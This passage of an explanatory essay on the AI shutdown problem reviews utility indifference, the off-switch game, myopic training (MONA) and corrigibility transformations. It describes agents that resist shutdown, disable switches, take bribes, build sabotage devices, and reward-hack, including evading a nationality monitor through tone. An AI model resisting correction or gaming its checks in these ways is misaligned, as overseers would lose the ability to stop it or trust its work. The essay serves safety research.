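The new calculation also gives the agent a reason to protect its instructions for what to do after a press. The compensating reward subtracts what a properly working agent would earn in the new job. If the agent corrupted those instructions, it would earn less than the amount subtracted and bear the loss itself. But if it lost the equipment for building electric cars, the amount subtracted would fall too, and the compensating reward would rise to make up for the loss. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 whenever the new job could no longer earn a minimum amount. The agent then gave up one car to protect its electric-car production, and when it built a second assembly line,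 it chose one that it could stop. The penalty doesn't cover a line that makes only petrol engines, because the reward function counts finished cars.

| Failure | Original correction | Causal indifference | Car-factory design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to prevent or cause a press | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Arranging a press after bad luck | Remains | Removed | Removed if arranging it has a cost |
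| Building successors that can't be stopped | Remains | Removed | Removed for the main task only |
| Disabling the button for a small side benefit | Remains | Partly removed | Remains unless disabling it is costly |
| Making improvements nobody will use | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Manipulation that also helps with the job | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Holtman's agent is still sensitive to small side benefits. It left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced one step's production by 1 per cent, but pressed or disabled it if doing so raised production by 1 per cent. Holtman proposes making interference take a lot of effort. For example, the agent could depend on a steady stream of signed messages that permit it to continue. To avoid shutdown, it would then have to steal or crack the key used to sign them.

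The agent can also accept a bribe to remove its correction. In one simulation, it refused four extra petrol cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function raised the necessary bribe to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too high a penalty would lead the agent to spend heavily on protecting its reward function from remote dangers such as giant meteorites. The agent would also give in to anyone who threatened to change the function unless it handed over two cars, even if the threat was barely credible.

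While trying to complete a proof, Holtman found another way for the agent to increase its compensating reward. It could build a device that would sabotage electric-car production only if the agent ran on the new job's reward function alone. The agent always runs on the combined function, so the device would never be triggered. But the amount to subtract was calculated as if the agent ran on the new job's function alone, so building the device would increase the compensating reward. When Holtman added this option to the simulation, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press to collect the reward sooner. Holtman fixed this by using the combined function in the calculation as well.

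The proofs assume that the agent maximises utility and can keep its reward function intact. Holtman argues that they also apply to an agent that is still learning about the world, provided that its model is consistent enough at each moment. A trained neural network that estimates the two values separately might not meet that requirement. With a long effective horizon, a small percentage difference between its estimates could outweigh the one car in ten that the agent gives up by lobbying.

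## Does uncertainty about human wishes replace the reward?

A designer could change the agent's goal instead of adding a compliance reward. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot's only aim is to do what is best for a particular human. She knows what that is, but the robot is unsure. If she reaches for the off switch, her decision is evidence about what is best for her, so the robot may prefer to be switched off.

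### The incentive to defer

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can bypass her and act, for example by disabling the switch first. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose she knows U and allows the action only when U is positive. The robot's incentive to defer is then

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

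where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is the value of deferring. For each possible U, the human picks the better of acting, worth U, and stopping, worth 0. The second term is the most the robot can achieve alone. It has to make one choice for all the possibilities together, so it gets either E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off.

Suppose the action's value to the human, U, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot defers, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The incentive to defer is therefore 4, the average harm the human prevents. This incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good still gains 0.1 by deferring.

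The robot has an incentive to wait only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time instead, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would still be worth 2. Utility indifference compensates an agent for shutdown regardless of the cause, but the robot in this game accepts shutdown because the human's choice is evidence about U.

### When the human makes mistakes

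If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-\varepsilon) - 0.4 \times 10\,\varepsilon = 6 - 10\varepsilon$$

This is more than 2 only while ε is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 90 per cent sure it should act defers only if the human's error rate is below 10 per cent, and one that is 99 per cent sure defers only if it is below 1 per cent.

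Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Five numbers are enough: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain g if it is good, the average loss ℓ if it is bad, and the human's error rate in each case. Let ε₊ be the probability that she stops a good action and ε₋ the probability that she allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

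$$p\,g\,(1-\varepsilon_+) - (1-p)\,\ell\,\varepsilon_-$$

(The theorem as printed has a slip in the last factor, but the proof is right.) Deferring beats acting if

$$(1-p)\,\ell\,(1-\varepsilon_-) > p\,g\,\varepsilon_+$$

The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is the benefit she blocks. In the example, the condition becomes 4(1 − ε₋) > 6ε₊. If she never stops a good action, the robot has no reason to bypass her, however many bad ones she lets through. But an overcautious overseer can give the robot a reason to resist even if she catches every bad action. In the example, the robot does better to disable the switch if she also stops more than two thirds of the good ones.

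Even rare mistakes can remove an assistant's incentive to ask before acting. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant that thinks a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking a user who never errs is worth 40.5. With an error rate of ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The user might lie, deceive herself or be misheard, and Neth sees no reason to assume that such errors are rarer than that.

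Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′(U) measures how sharply the chance of her approval rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices track what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. For a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, the first term is tiny because the car knows what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would be weak evidence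 of whether the car was driving well.

Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain of human wishes than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. Complete obedience can also make a robot less useful. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what she wants can always do better for her than one that follows her orders literally. The paper nevertheless suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience.

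### A longer future

The original game lasts one round, so it has no discount factor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions to later work, but a small change to the example extends it to many steps. Suppose the coffee robot's work either helps people by 1 unit at every step, with probability 0.6, or harms them by 1 unit at every step, and the human decides once whether it should continue. At γ = 0.9, the whole future is worth +10 or −10, as before, and the incentive to defer is 4. The incentive rises to 40 at γ = 0.99 and 400 at γ = 0.999.

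When the future is longer, the robot loses more from a shutdown if its work is good, but also avoids more harm if its work is bad. Both grow in the same proportion, so the error rate the robot tolerates stays at 40 per cent. This is an advantage over a fixed bonus, which has to be recalculated for every horizon.

The result depends on the human judging the robot's whole future. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) give an example where the human judges one action at a time. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) Their robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and +1 per round. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad, but the other might be good, and 99 rounds remain. It therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest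 of the round, and proposes the second action in the next one.

Freedman and Gleave repair this by letting the human also answer "wait". If she wants the robot to try something else, she says so, and an order to shut down then means that nothing it could do would help. The repair works for a human who never errs, but a plan that runs for many rounds is harder to judge than a single action, so they expect her to make more mistakes as plans get longer. In the model with β, by contrast, she errs less as the stakes grow. At β = 10 she errs 27 per cent of the time when 10 units are at stake, but only about once in 22,000 decisions when 100 are. People probably do take more care over important decisions, but care does not enable them to predict how a complicated plan will turn out, so the model's assumption looks too optimistic for long plans.

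She could instead approve each small step, which is easier to judge. But every question takes up her time, and the robot will ask only if the harm she is likely to prevent outweighs the interruption. A household robot that asks before rinsing each plate is safe but practically useless. Freedman and Gleave find some comfort in the fact that when their robots fail, they usually pause or act cautiously and rarely carry out the plan that the human has just rejected.

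### What happens as the robot learns

The robot's incentive to defer comes from its doubt about whether its work is good, and a robot that runs for a long time has more opportunity to resolve that doubt. If its confidence rises from 60 to 96 per cent while its effective horizon lengthens from 10 to 100 steps, the incentive remains at 4 (0.40 × 10 before, 0.04 × 100 after).

An AI may have reason to resist shutdown even while it is still unsure what people want. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work, describes an AI that is unsure which of several goals is right and believes that people know. When they move to shut it down, it concludes that its current guess is wrong. Shutting down may then be better than pursuing a compromise between the remaining candidates. But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is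 right, and then pursue that goal itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also recognised this possibility, and their result assumes that the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information.

Suppose the coffee robot can tell after ten steps of work whether it is helping or harming people, and switches itself off if it finds that it is doing harm. It can either ask the human first or disable the switch and find out for itself.

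| Discount factor γ | Act without asking and never learn | Disable the switch, then learn | Defer to a human who never errs | Human error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 3.4 | 6 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 56.2 | 60 | 6% |
| 0.999 | 200 | 596.0 | 600 | 0.7% |

However patient the robot is, the human can now prevent a loss of at most 4 units, the average harm from ten steps of possibly bad work. If she shuts it down by mistake, the robot loses an entire useful future, and that loss grows with the horizon. If she errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot still defers at γ = 0.99, but it would need a compliance reward of about 26 units at γ = 0.999 and about 296 at γ = 0.9999. For a patient agent that can learn in other ways, uncertainty about human wishes therefore reduces the compliance reward needed but does not replace it.

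Arbital's entry explains that a robot that can't learn what people want by watching them would have no reason to defer to them. The robot defers because it believes that what people do reflects what is good for them, and if that is true, it can also learn from what they do. If it could learn nothing from their behaviour, it would also learn nothing from an attempt to switch it off.

A robot that had correctly learned what people want would have little need of an off switch, and Freedman and Gleave accept that its loss of deference may be harmless. The loss is dangerous when the robot has become certain of something false. If it is convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream, her request for chocolate won't change its mind, because it can attribute the request to her reluctance to admit to such plain tastes.

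### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that a robot can be uncertain about what a human wants and still have no reason to listen to her. The paper's robot with a sign error believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and that the human knows which. Both values are higher than the 1 it would get from the safe action, so nothing she could say would change its choice, and it ignores her order to shut down.

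Wrong prior beliefs or a wrong discount rate can have the same effect. Suppose an action gives people 10 units of value now and takes away 20 units twenty steps later. If they discount at γ = 0.99, the action is worth about −6 to them and they will try to stop it. A robot that assumes they discount at 0.9 values the action at about +8 and treats their objection as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot check its model by obeying for a fixed number of steps and then testing whether the model would have predicted the orders it received. If the model fails the test, the robot defers from then on. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes an error that this test misses. A robot that can't tell two actions apart will record a perfect score whenever the human chooses the better one, and then carry out the worse one itself. If the better action is shutting down, the robot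 passes the test and never shuts down. The paper therefore recommends a small, separately verified module that enforces shutdown even if the rest of the system has many errors. The robot would also need a reason not to remove the module.

Designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down a correct reward function. Neth concludes that if the human's signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior beliefs about her preferences, which are presumably just as hard to get right. Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the hotel assistant is willing to hear the user's answer, but it will book the room whatever she says.

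The proof that free information never makes a decision worse on average assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse information because it could be misleading. An agent that suspects its own updating is unreliable may refuse it too, and Neth thinks advanced systems will have good reason to suspect this, because exact updating is often computationally infeasible.

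### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In one of its examples, an assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code was written for an old or a new operating system, and the user knows which system she has. All four combinations are equally likely.

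| User's system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she gives the same answers, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant bypasses her because the decision depends on information she lacks, even though they have exactly the same goal and she makes no mistakes with the information she has.

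If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed never needs to bypass a rational user. Partial improvements in communication or in the user's knowledge are less dependable. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number. Once she knows the full number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking under the best plan. Adding one more possible message can also make an assistant that always defers hardly ever do so. Better monitoring tools therefore won't necessarily make a system more likely to wait for its overseer.

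### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game does not rely on uncertainty about human wishes. In this game, the source of the earlier formula for the penalty on unsafe actions, a control layer around an existing agent chooses whether to act or ask the human. The agent itself is not retrained. The human can correct an action or shut the system down only if the layer asks.

Their main theorem covers games in which the players' interests are linked in a particular way and the human gains no separate benefit from being asked. If the layer does better by acting than by asking in some situation, switching to acting can't make the human worse off. In the simplest case, both share the same reward and the result is true by definition. If each player's reward may differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01, this limit is 0.4 units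 at γ = 0.9 and 40 at γ = 0.999, so small differences between their rewards matter more as the horizon lengthens.

The basic shared reward consists entirely of costs and penalties, so no future can be worth more than zero. If the off state also counts as zero, the layer loses nothing by being shut down. The design avoids the conflict between compliance and continuation value by keeping the task reward out of the layer's objective. A second theorem bounds the resulting loss in task performance, but when oversight leads to shutdown, the theorem applies only if shutting down is nearly as good for the task as continuing.

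Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a small grid world where lava had appeared across the agent's usual route after its training. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. After 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and both players learned to step in about 28 per cent of the time instead of half.

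They also trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters on 144 office and household tasks with underspecified instructions. One copy served as the agent's control layer and the other played the human. The pair learned to stop and check at risky points, such as deciding which guests should have access to a smart lock. Each task had only two or three such decisions, and in the smart-lock example halting still earned 6 points, compared with 30 for full success. So the control layer never had to give up a large long-term reward to ask.

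## Does making the agent short-sighted solve the problem?

A designer could also leave the task reward unchanged and make the agent discount future reward more heavily. A myopic agent (γ = 0) gives future reward no weight, so it has no incentive to protect that reward from a shutdown.

If resisting carries no penalty, the break-even payment at shutdown is γr/(1 − γ), which falls from 99r at γ = 0.99 to 0.11r at γ = 0.1 and about 0.01r at γ = 0.01. At γ = 0, any payment above zero is enough, however long the job lasts and however fast the task reward grows.

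A short-sighted agent also leaves the overseer more room for error. The compliance rewards that make the coffee robot obey without seeking shutdown run from γr/(1 − γ) to r/(1 − γ), a range that is always r wide. At γ = 0.99 the range is 99r to 100r, so the overseer has to set the reward to within about one per cent. At γ = 0 she can offer anything between 0 and r.

The compliance reward must reach the robot in the same step as it obeys, because a myopic robot gives no weight to a reward that arrives one step later. An overseer who waits to confirm that the robot has shut down can't deliver the reward in time. Obeying must also not require the robot to give up any other reward within that step. If it could block the switch with one arm while pouring coffee with the other, obeying would mean giving up a cup, and the compliance reward would have to be at least r.

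### What short-sightedness costs

Suppose the robot can spend one step adjusting its coffee machine. It loses r now and gains an extra x at every later step. The adjustment is worthwhile to the robot only if

$$\frac{\gamma x}{1-\gamma} > r, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad x > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, r$$

| Discount factor γ | Break-even payment at shutdown | Extra reward per step needed to justify the adjustment |
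|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.11r | 9r |
| 0.5 | r | r |
| 0.9 | 9r | 0.11r |
| 0.99 | 99r | 0.01r |

The two amounts multiply to r² for any γ above zero, so if a lower γ cuts the reward needed for obedience to a tenth, an investment has to yield ten times as much before the robot will make it. Resisting shutdown is also an investment, because the robot gives up a step's work to secure later reward. The designer therefore can't use γ to discourage resistance without discouraging useful investments too. This is a simple case of the trade-off between patience and usefulness that Thornley describes. At γ = 0, the robot would never stop to refill its water tank while it had enough water for one more cup. Once the tank was empty, it would have no reason to prefer refilling it to standing still.

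Another drawback is that when a small reward is enough to make the agent obey, other people can win its cooperation just as easily. If the overseer offers 0.01r for shutting down, a thief can offer 0.02r for staying on. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that many AI systems that pursue reward or similar signs of success would be satisfied with so little that hostile people or other AI systems could easily win them over.

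### A limited horizon

A designer might settle for an agent that plans a little way ahead. Suppose it counts the rewards of H steps in full, including the present one, and ignores everything later. Resisting shutdown takes it k steps, during which it earns nothing, and afterwards it earns ρ per step. The break-even payment is then

$$b = (H-k)\,\rho$$

if k is smaller than H, and zero otherwise.

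With H = 10 and k = 1, the coffee robot needs a compliance reward of 9r to break even, the same as a discounting robot with γ = 0.9. If it needed ten steps to get away from the overseer, it would have no reason to try. But a more capable robot might take control of 100 coffee machines as soon as it was free and earn 100r per step. Its break-even reward would be 900r, nearly as much as the 999r that the ordinary robot needs at γ = 0.999.

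A limited horizon therefore makes an agent safe only if the agent can't gain much by resisting shutdown within that horizon. This depends on the agent's abilities, which may grow after the designer has chosen H. A one-hour horizon may be harmless in a coffee robot but dangerous in a system that can break into other computers within minutes.

### Letting the overseer look ahead

A myopic agent could still do long-term work if someone else supplied the foresight. Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. She can rate refilling the water tank highly because she knows the robot will need the water later.

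*Abstract approval-direction* argues that corrigible behaviour seems to follow almost immediately from this design. Its example is an agent that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. Even an agent of modest intelligence could predict that the user would object. Similarly, an approval-directed coffee robot would shut down on request as long as it expected the overseer to rate shutting down above blocking her hand. Her rating replaces the compliance reward and doesn't have to grow with the length of the job.

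Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent first attempts a whole task, as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning. The training program then cuts the record of the attempt into single steps. For each step, it adds the immediate reward to an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Finally, it adjusts the agent towards actions with a higher total for that one step. If A(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, the two methods aim for the highest value of

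$$\underbrace{r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots}_{\text{ordinary reinforcement learning}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{r(s,a) + A(s,a)}_{\text{MONA}}$$

MONA gives an action credit for the results the overseer expects from it, but not for its actual later results. If an agent finds a strange plan that would earn high reward ten steps later, training doesn't reinforce the first step unless the overseer sees merit in it. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones.

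### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps. They did not test shutdown. None of their three environments contains an off switch, a person who asks the agent to stop, or a reward for complying.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash (a small Google language model, now several generations old) solved programming problems in two steps, first writing tests for a program and then writing the program. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of those tests the program passed.

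With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, using an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the MONA agents earned less of the training reward on average but did better on thorough tests they hadn't seen.

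In the second environment, the same model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

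The agents given ordinary training scored above 0.4 without setting off the monitor. They described English applicants, who were marked for rejection in the data, more negatively than Welsh ones, and then based their decisions on the tone of those descriptions. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and their decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed the nationality on an application. The researchers ran the training five times with each method.

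The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But it can push one box in front of the camera and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the original data. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. MONA also stopped the cheating in an agent that had already learned to cheat.

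Camera Dropbox is the closest to a shutdown problem, because the agent makes an early effort to disable something that would end its episode. The result suggests that one-step training can remove this kind of incentive. But the approval scores came from a policy that already behaved as intended, so the simulated overseer had the right answer at every step, which a real overseer would have to work out.

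In the same environment, cheating became more common as Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon from 1 step towards the full 50. When they changed the boxes so that the agent needed two or three to block the camera, it could plan further ahead without cheating. This fits the formula for a limited horizon, in which an agent gains nothing by resisting if that takes longer than its horizon. But as Farquhar and colleagues point out, designers won't know in practice how many steps the easiest way of cheating takes.

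A longer horizon doesn't always produce a more successful agent. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They therefore could not prove in general that a shorter horizon rules out a given class of reward hacks. A short-sighted agent may still take the first step of a harmful plan if that step earns a high reward by itself.

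### Where the approval comes from

The method works only if approval doesn't depend on results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used the outcome as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the fixed copy picked up on it. In the extreme case, if an overseer waits for the final outcome and rewards each action based on it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

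Approval can also give the agent the overseer's long-term aims. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a one-step agent behaves as well as a perfect planner if the approval equals the future reward that planner would expect. Suppose a program awards the coffee robot approval according to the number of future cups the program expects, discounted at γ = 0.99. Blocking the overseer's hand then earns 99 units of approval and obeying earns none, so the robot resists even though it looks only one step ahead. To avoid this, the overseer has to approve of shutdown when she asks for it, regardless of how much future coffee is lost.

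A myopic agent can also try to influence the approval it gets for its current action. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that myopic training greatly reduces the opportunities to exploit a flawed reward, but that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback. For example, the coffee robot might respond to a request to stop by arguing persuasively for carrying on, and win approval that way.

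*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on what could go wrong with short-sighted agents, discusses a partial remedy in which the overseer decides whether to approve an action without having been influenced by it. But she has to learn something about the action to judge it. If an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI, reading the novel may persuade her to approve of it, but she can't tell what effect it will have without reading it.

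Heath tested MONA with an imperfect overseer by replacing the ideal approval scores in Camera Dropbox with scores from a simple trained classifier. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat. Heath also ran most settings only once. The result therefore does not show whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer once the agent becomes competent.

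### Long-term behaviour at γ = 0

Setting γ to zero doesn't always produce a myopic agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with the game that the earlier example of leaving units for the next day's agent was based on. At each step, the agent either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds 1/2 to its present reward and subtracts 1 from its next reward. Always defecting averages −1/2 per step and always cooperating averages 0, but an agent with γ = 0 should still defect every time.

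Agents that learned by plain policy gradients did not cooperate. Krueger and colleagues also tried adding population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many agents then cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner still ignored its future reward, but selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

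Q-learning could fail without such selection. In three of five runs at γ = 0, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, it mostly saw a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −1/2 for defecting after defection, which made cooperation look better than it was.

Krueger and colleagues found a partial remedy in moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. In most settings this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain training, though in one it stayed as high as 20 per cent. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had led to larger changes in users' interests.

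The game is tiny, but resisting shutdown, like cooperating, means a small sacrifice now for a gain later. Developers who train several versions of a model and keep the one that performs best over a month also select for performance over a longer period than the training reward covers. If versions that are hard to interrupt do better, this selection could favour resistance even at γ = 0.

The MONA experiments later tested one-step training on language models as well as simple agents. They used policy gradients without population-based selection, and the one-step limit held, as expected from the 2020 results. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* draws a similar distinction, expecting ordinary policy-gradient training to teach reward-seeking agents not to make sacrifices for other copies of themselves, but warning that selection between whole policies could have the opposite effect.

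### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

One-step training can also produce a model with long-term aims, as in the gold-coin example, where short episodes didn't determine how far ahead the learned goal reached. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes a reason to learn multi-step reward hacks but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't use them. A model might, for instance, pursue them because of a character its developers gave it in other training. OpenAI notes that a model may also seek a grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Such a model would have a reason to resist shutdown, however much approval it earned in training.

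*Open Problems with Myopia* shows that an agent that cares only about the present might still act as if it cared about the future. In its example, pressing a button gives an agent 1 unit of reward in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press the button, but it may reason that its predecessor in the previous episode thought exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it gets 0.

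An agent that is unsure when it is acting may reach the same decision. If pressing the button takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000, an agent will not press it if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past that step. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) mentions a more speculative case, in which a myopic AI believes it is in a simulation. Whoever ran the simulation would control even its immediate reward.

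These scenarios require an agent that reasons about copies of itself or simulations, and training could discourage such reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents that deliberately ignore these possibilities. A designer would still have to ensure that the agent never modified itself to consider them.

A simpler problem is that myopia doesn't determine what the agent wants in the present. A robot whose only goal is to be switched on at the end of the current step doesn't care about the future, but it will block every attempt to switch it off. A compliance reward won't change this if the robot doesn't value reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

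### Long-term work from short-sighted systems

Even a reliable form of myopia would have to compete with agents that plan ahead. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding it, because no human overseer would have seen its value in advance. They did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking by other means.

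Carlsmith expects strong pressure to train AI systems for long-term goals, because people want long-term results, such as a profitable company a year from now. Even training a chatbot to be harmless involves the distant future, because its developers want it to refuse to help build a bomb whether the bomb will go off tomorrow or in ten years.

But Carlsmith argues that a short-sighted system can do a lot of long-term work. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. An AI system proposes one step at a time and cares only about the reward you give it for each proposal. If you can recognise a good next step, even one you couldn't have thought of yourself, the system's best way to earn that reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars. Switching the system off halfway would set back your plan, but the system would lose nothing it cares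 about, so a small compliance reward would be enough to get it to accept shutdown.

The example assumes that the system can't seize control of the reward and that you can tell good steps from bad ones. A plan for making a billion dollars might include moving the system to computers that nobody can easily switch off, since an interruption would delay the profits. The system would only have to expect you to like this step to suggest it, even if it had no wish to survive. You would have to notice the danger.

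Carlsmith thinks short-sighted systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as writing papers, running short experiments, finding bugs and testing security, because people can check the results fairly quickly. He concedes that some necessary tasks may be too hard to check, and that it may be fairly easy to turn a powerful short-sighted system into a long-term planner. A short program that carried out each suggestion and prompted the system for the next one might be enough. He also thinks people may well train agents with long-term goals even for work that short-sighted ones could do.

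## Can an agent plan far ahead without counting what shutdown would cost it?

A myopic agent will shut down for a tiny compliance reward, but someone else has to supply the foresight for long-term work. If the overseer supplies it by scoring each action on how many future cups of coffee it is expected to produce, the coffee robot will resist shutdown again. Researchers have looked for ways to keep the foresight without counting what the agent would lose by shutting down. One proposal scores actions as if the agent could refuse shutdown without losing anything, another removes the agent's preferences about how long it runs, and a third puts obedience above any amount of task reward.

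### Scoring actions as if refusal were free

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns an ordinary goal, with its own reward function and discount factor γ, into a new goal with γ = 0. The transformation applies to requests that arrive through "proper channels", which the designer chooses, so the agent can still defend itself against a thief who tries to switch it off.

With each action, the agent also decides whether to accept or refuse any shutdown request that arrives during that step. It loses nothing by refusing. An agent with the original goal would refuse every request, so it would have no reason to give up anything to disable the switch.

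The new goal then pays the agent at once for the action it chooses. If Q(s, a, refuse) is the long-run value of action a in state s under the original goal when the agent refuses requests, the new reward is

$$R_C = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if the agent accepts requests} \\ 0 & \text{if it refuses them} \end{cases}$$

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent receives the value of refusing even when it accepts.

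Suppose someone is certain to ask the coffee robot to shut down during the current step. The original goal has γ = 0.99 and a task reward of 1, and the robot loses one cup if it disables the switch.

| Option | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Make coffee, refuse requests | 100 | 100 |
| Make coffee, accept requests | 1 | 100 + δ |
| Disable the switch, refuse requests | 99 | 99 |
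| Disable the switch, accept requests | 99 | 99 + δ |

Under the original goal, the robot makes coffee and refuses shutdown. If it couldn't refuse, it would disable the switch, because that scores 99 rather than 1. An ordinary compliance reward would have to be 99 to make it accept shutdown. Under the new goal, making coffee and accepting shutdown is best for any positive δ, even 0.001, because the score already includes 99 later cups that the robot will never make. At γ = 0.999 the scores are about ten times as large, but δ can stay the same.

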